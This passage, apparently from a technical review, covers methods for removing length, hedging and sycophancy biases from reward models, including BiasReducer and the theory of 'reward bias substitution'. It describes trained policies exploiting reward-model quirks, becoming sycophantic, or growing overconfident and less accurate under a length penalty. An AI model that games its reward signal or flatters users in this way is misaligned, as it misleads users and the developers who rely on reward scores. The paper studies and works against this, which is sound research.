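The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a value of 1 removes the direction completely. If the reward model has a linear output layer with weights $w$, the corrected score is

$$w^\top h' = w^\top h - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The factor $w^\top p$ measures how much the score rises along the wordy direction. If it is 0.4, and a padded answer has $p^\top h = 3$ while a concise one has 1, wordiness gives the padded answer a 0.8-point advantage, which the correction removes. If $w^\top p$ is negative, as it should be for a model that penalizes padding, the same formula restores the points the padded answer lost. With $\alpha = 1$, the padded and concise answers used to compute $p$ get the same average score after the correction, because the average difference between their hidden states lies entirely along $p$. The informative tests therefore use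 other responses or measure accuracy.

In those tests, the correction significantly reduced the length bias of the old DeBERTa model and the opposite bias of the newer ones, without lowering accuracy on concise answers. Fein and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

The best result came from a second direction, which the researchers built from answers with and without the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the correction, the models preferred the direct version of an answer almost regardless of whether they could rank the answers correctly. Afterward, all five models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Plausibly, a large, constant preference for directness had been masking a smaller one that depended on whether the model could rank the answers correctly.

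This correction did not work well for sycophancy or for the preference for particular language models' styles. Agreement with the user depends on how the response relates to the prompt, so a single direction may not capture it. Lamparth and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with this one, later retested the method with best-of-n. The quality of the selected responses rose for four of the five reward models.

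The same correction would work on a multi-objective reward model. Removing $p$ from the shared hidden state changes each attribute score by $\alpha\,(w_j^\top p)(p^\top h)$, where $w_j$ is the weight vector of that attribute's head. This has the same form as ArmoRM's adjustment, which subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score. ArmoRM measures verbosity with a head trained on ratings of ordinary responses, whereas the projection uses a direction taken from matched pairs, which, unlike those ratings, hold the question and the correctness of the answer fixed.

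### Choosing the edits for each dataset

To use any of these methods, a developer must already know which bias to correct. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare corrections for seven features and use the data to choose which ones to apply. The features are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

An encoder first learns one coordinate $z_a$ for each feature $a$. It trains on about 54,000 preference pairs, using both natural differences, such as word counts, and deliberate rewrites that add or remove a feature. An extra coordinate absorbs changes that all rewrites have in common, so that the encoder doesn't mistake a language model's writing style for, say, confidence. The method then computes the direction $C_a = \text{Cov}(h, z_a)$, in which the hidden state varies with the feature, and edits only the output weights:

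$$w_a = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\, C_a$$

For each feature, the researchers choose the strength $\lambda$ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points.

On a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the original score varies with each one, and again by how much each feature's edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the top edit or up to four edits in turn. This step uses the responses and their scores but doesn't require data on which responses people prefer.

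The table gives average accuracy for five single-score reward models. The RRM baseline fine-tunes the reward model on extra pairs, such as a response to the prompt paired with a response written for another prompt.

| Test | Original | RRM | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard comparisons | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
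| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

These gains are large for a method that changes one vector of weights, but two of the tests can't detect overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. A program that always picks the shorter response would score 100%. In RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, the right answer always has the plainer style, so a program that always picks the plainer response would also score 100%.

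Some edits reverse the bias rather than just removing it. At $\lambda = 1$, the edited score no longer varies with the feature along $C_a$, and at 1.5 it varies half as much as before in the opposite direction. For the Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, BiasReducer selected a strength of 1.5 for the length edit on Arena-StyleConflict. This raised accuracy by 16.4 points, compared with 4.0 for a single edit at strength 1. Most of the gain therefore came from penalizing length, which is correct by design on this test.

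Choosing a single edit for each dataset raised accuracy more on average than using a fixed edit selected once on the original preference pairs, but not on every test. On RM-Bench, the fixed edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the edit chosen for that dataset. On the other two tests, choosing for the dataset was clearly better (15.7 points against 10.1, and 6.0 against 1.0).

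The experiments with policies are better evidence because they can reveal overcorrection. Liu, Miao and colleagues used a 7B Mistral reward model, with and without edits, to train two small policies. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged responses to 100 new prompts:

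| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1 to 10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

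The edits prevented most of the growth in length for Qwen and all of it for Llama, with no loss of judged quality. The sycophancy results are similar, but each figure is based on only a handful of responses. With best-of-n, the edited reward model also chose shorter responses of about the same quality. When it chose from 256 Qwen candidates, the selected responses averaged 228 words instead of 265.

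### How a correction can move a bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one feature from a score can lead the policy to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. This can happen when two features are correlated in the policy's responses, because training on one then also changes the other.

For normally distributed features, a score that is a weighted sum of them, and a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the best policy shifts the average of feature $j$ by

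$$\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_k \text{Cov}(j,k)\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the score. In an invented example, length and confidence each have a variance of 1 in the policy's responses, and their correlation is −0.5, since hedges and caveats take up words. The score gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Training then shifts length by $1 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ and confidence by $-0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0$. The reward for confidence is there all along, but the reward for length cancels it out.

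| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

With the length weight removed, responses get shorter than they were before training, and confidence rises by 0.5. The weight on confidence doesn't change, so a developer who checked only the score's weights would see the length bias disappear but miss the rise in confidence. A partial correction that leaves a length weight of 0.25 keeps length at its starting value, but confidence still rises.

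The contrast is sharper with best-of-n selection. With 16 candidates, the original score selects responses of average confidence that are 1.53 standard deviations longer than usual. The corrected score depends only on confidence, so it selects the most confident of the 16, which is 1.77 standard deviations above average. A real score would also depend partly on quality, which would weaken both effects.

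Lamparth and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r' = r - \lambda\, \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
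|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident while answering fewer questions correctly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage. The policies trained on the reward model alone, without a penalty, kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

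It is weaker evidence about correcting a real length bias, because the researchers set the penalty by hand instead of fitting it to a measured bias, and this reward model has little preference for length. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the model was less accurate when the correct answer was padded. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 34 tokens is worth 2.7 points, so the penalty may have been too strong. The fall in TriviaQA accuracy is also much larger than the rise in confidence, and a policy penalized for length could lose accuracy for other reasons, such as leaving out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do harm outside the feature it targets, but it doesn't establish that the harm came from the reward model's preference for confident wording.

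Sycophancy may also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favor agreement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy. When two features are correlated, a model can learn to substitute one for the other during training, but it doesn't always do so.

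### Why an audit set isn't enough

An audit set can show how much a score depends on length in a fixed collection of responses. In the invented example, the effect of removing length also depended on how length and confidence are correlated in the policy's own responses, which an audit set drawn from elsewhere doesn't show. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on an audit set alone can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

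The proof builds four cases that look the same on the audit set. Each response has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The score adds all three with equal weight, while the true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the correction removes length from the score completely. The cases differ only in the policy that the developer starts from. With $\beta = 1$, removing length has these effects:

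| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful correction | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

(The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1.)

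All four rows use the same audit set, the same two scores and the same true quality labels, so ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with length are also the same. Yet the correction improves quality for two of the policies and lowers it for the other two. Removing the reward for length lowers quality when a policy's longer responses tend to be better, because that reward had also been raising quality.

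The label "bias substitution" fits the third row poorly, because confidence there falls from 1.5 standard deviations above its starting point to 1.0, meaning the policy exploits it less. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in another spurious feature as substitution in either direction. The theorem's proof works the same way with a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5. Confidence then rises from 0.5 to 1.0, which matches the ordinary meaning of "substitution".

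The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit sets may still be useful, and the harmful cases may be rare. The theorem also assumes that the policy's responses differ from those in the audit set. If the audit responses come from the original policy and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can predict how the trained policy will behave by averaging over the responses, with each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works well only while the trained policy stays close to the original. If the trained policy mostly writes responses that the original almost never wrote, a sample from the original will contain too few of them.

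Rankings on an audit set also don't show the size of the gaps between scores. In the example with length and confidence, removing the length weight lowers the standard deviation of the score from 0.87 to 0.50. With the same KL penalty, the policy then gains less reward by moving away from the reference model. Some reinforcement learning software rescales rewards to a standard spread during training. If it restored the original spread here, the shift in confidence would grow from 0.5 to 0.87. The same correction can therefore have a larger side effect in one training setup than in another, even when every ranking is the same.

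### What a sufficient test measures

The paper's second theorem identifies measurements that are enough to distinguish all four outcomes. A tester trains one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, then compares their responses on average true quality and on the average of each feature that should not matter. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the changes in these averages. It is useful because it specifies what a developer has to report.

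They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning. The developer should then measure at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses, and report how the correction changed the spread of the scores. They also advise repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, because the theorem's four cases differ only in the starting policy.

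Few published tests come close to this. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. For five of the methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Another 12 papers measured trained or selected responses and reported an improvement, but didn't report how a stated set of other features changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias instead of moving it, and none measured confidence in the policy's responses. Some of the methods may well have worked despite the missing evidence.

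BiasReducer's test with trained policies has most of the recommended parts. It measures quality, length, verbosity and sycophancy in policies from two model families. Claude Sonnet 5 also recorded whether each response was more confident than its reasoning justified, but Liu, Miao and colleagues don't report those results. The published figures therefore can't rule out that the policies' shorter responses came with the same rise in confidence as in the GRPO experiment with a length penalty.

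The recommended test has limits, several of which Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. It compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones. It checks only the features on the tester's list, so the bias could move to another feature undetected. Lamparth and colleagues' definitions would usually count length as relevant to quality, because length partly reflects useful content, so if a correction led the policy to exploit length instead, the test might not count that as substitution. The test also needs a trustworthy measure of true quality, which exists for factual questions and math, but for advice or essays the tester has to rely on people or on another model, which may share the bias.

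### What this means for ArmoRM

Lamparth and colleagues name ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment as an example of the kind of correction they analyze. ArmoRM's developers fitted the adjustment's constants on UltraFeedback, so zero correlation with verbosity on that dataset is no evidence that the adjustment works. The correlation can differ in the responses of a policy trained with ArmoRM.

The shape of the length trend is one reason to expect a difference. Suppose a helpfulness score rises by 0.1 for every 100 words up to 200 words and then levels off, similar to the curve Zhao and colleagues found. If the reference dataset contains only responses under 200 words, the fitted correction subtracts 0.1 per 100 words. For a policy that writes 300 to 500 words, where the original score no longer rises with length, the corrected score falls by 0.1 for every additional 100 words. A reference dataset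 of longer responses would have given a smaller correction. (The example uses word counts instead of the verbosity score to simplify the arithmetic.)

In a simulation with a curved score, Lamparth and colleagues kept the score, starting policy and method the same and changed only the average of the target feature in the audit set. This moved the estimated dependence on that feature from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction lowered true quality with the first estimate and raised it with the second.

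The evidence from real policies is incomplete. Some of the policies that Meng and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's labels wrote longer responses than before training, and others wrote shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues examined SimPO among other methods, but nobody measured whether these policies also became more confident. ArmoRM's strong preference for bold text is also inconclusive, because Zhang and colleagues tested the model only with its adjustment in place.

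A developer could test the adjustment directly by sampling 16 responses to each prompt from the policy, ranking them with and without the adjustment while keeping the gating weights fixed, and comparing the top-ranked responses. Both rankings use the same attribute scores, so the second adds only a few multiplications per response. The prompts should include factual questions with known answers, and the comparison should cover accuracy, length, bold text, hedging and agreement with the user. If the adjustment turned out too strong or too weak for that policy, the developer could refit the constants within prompts, using the same responses.
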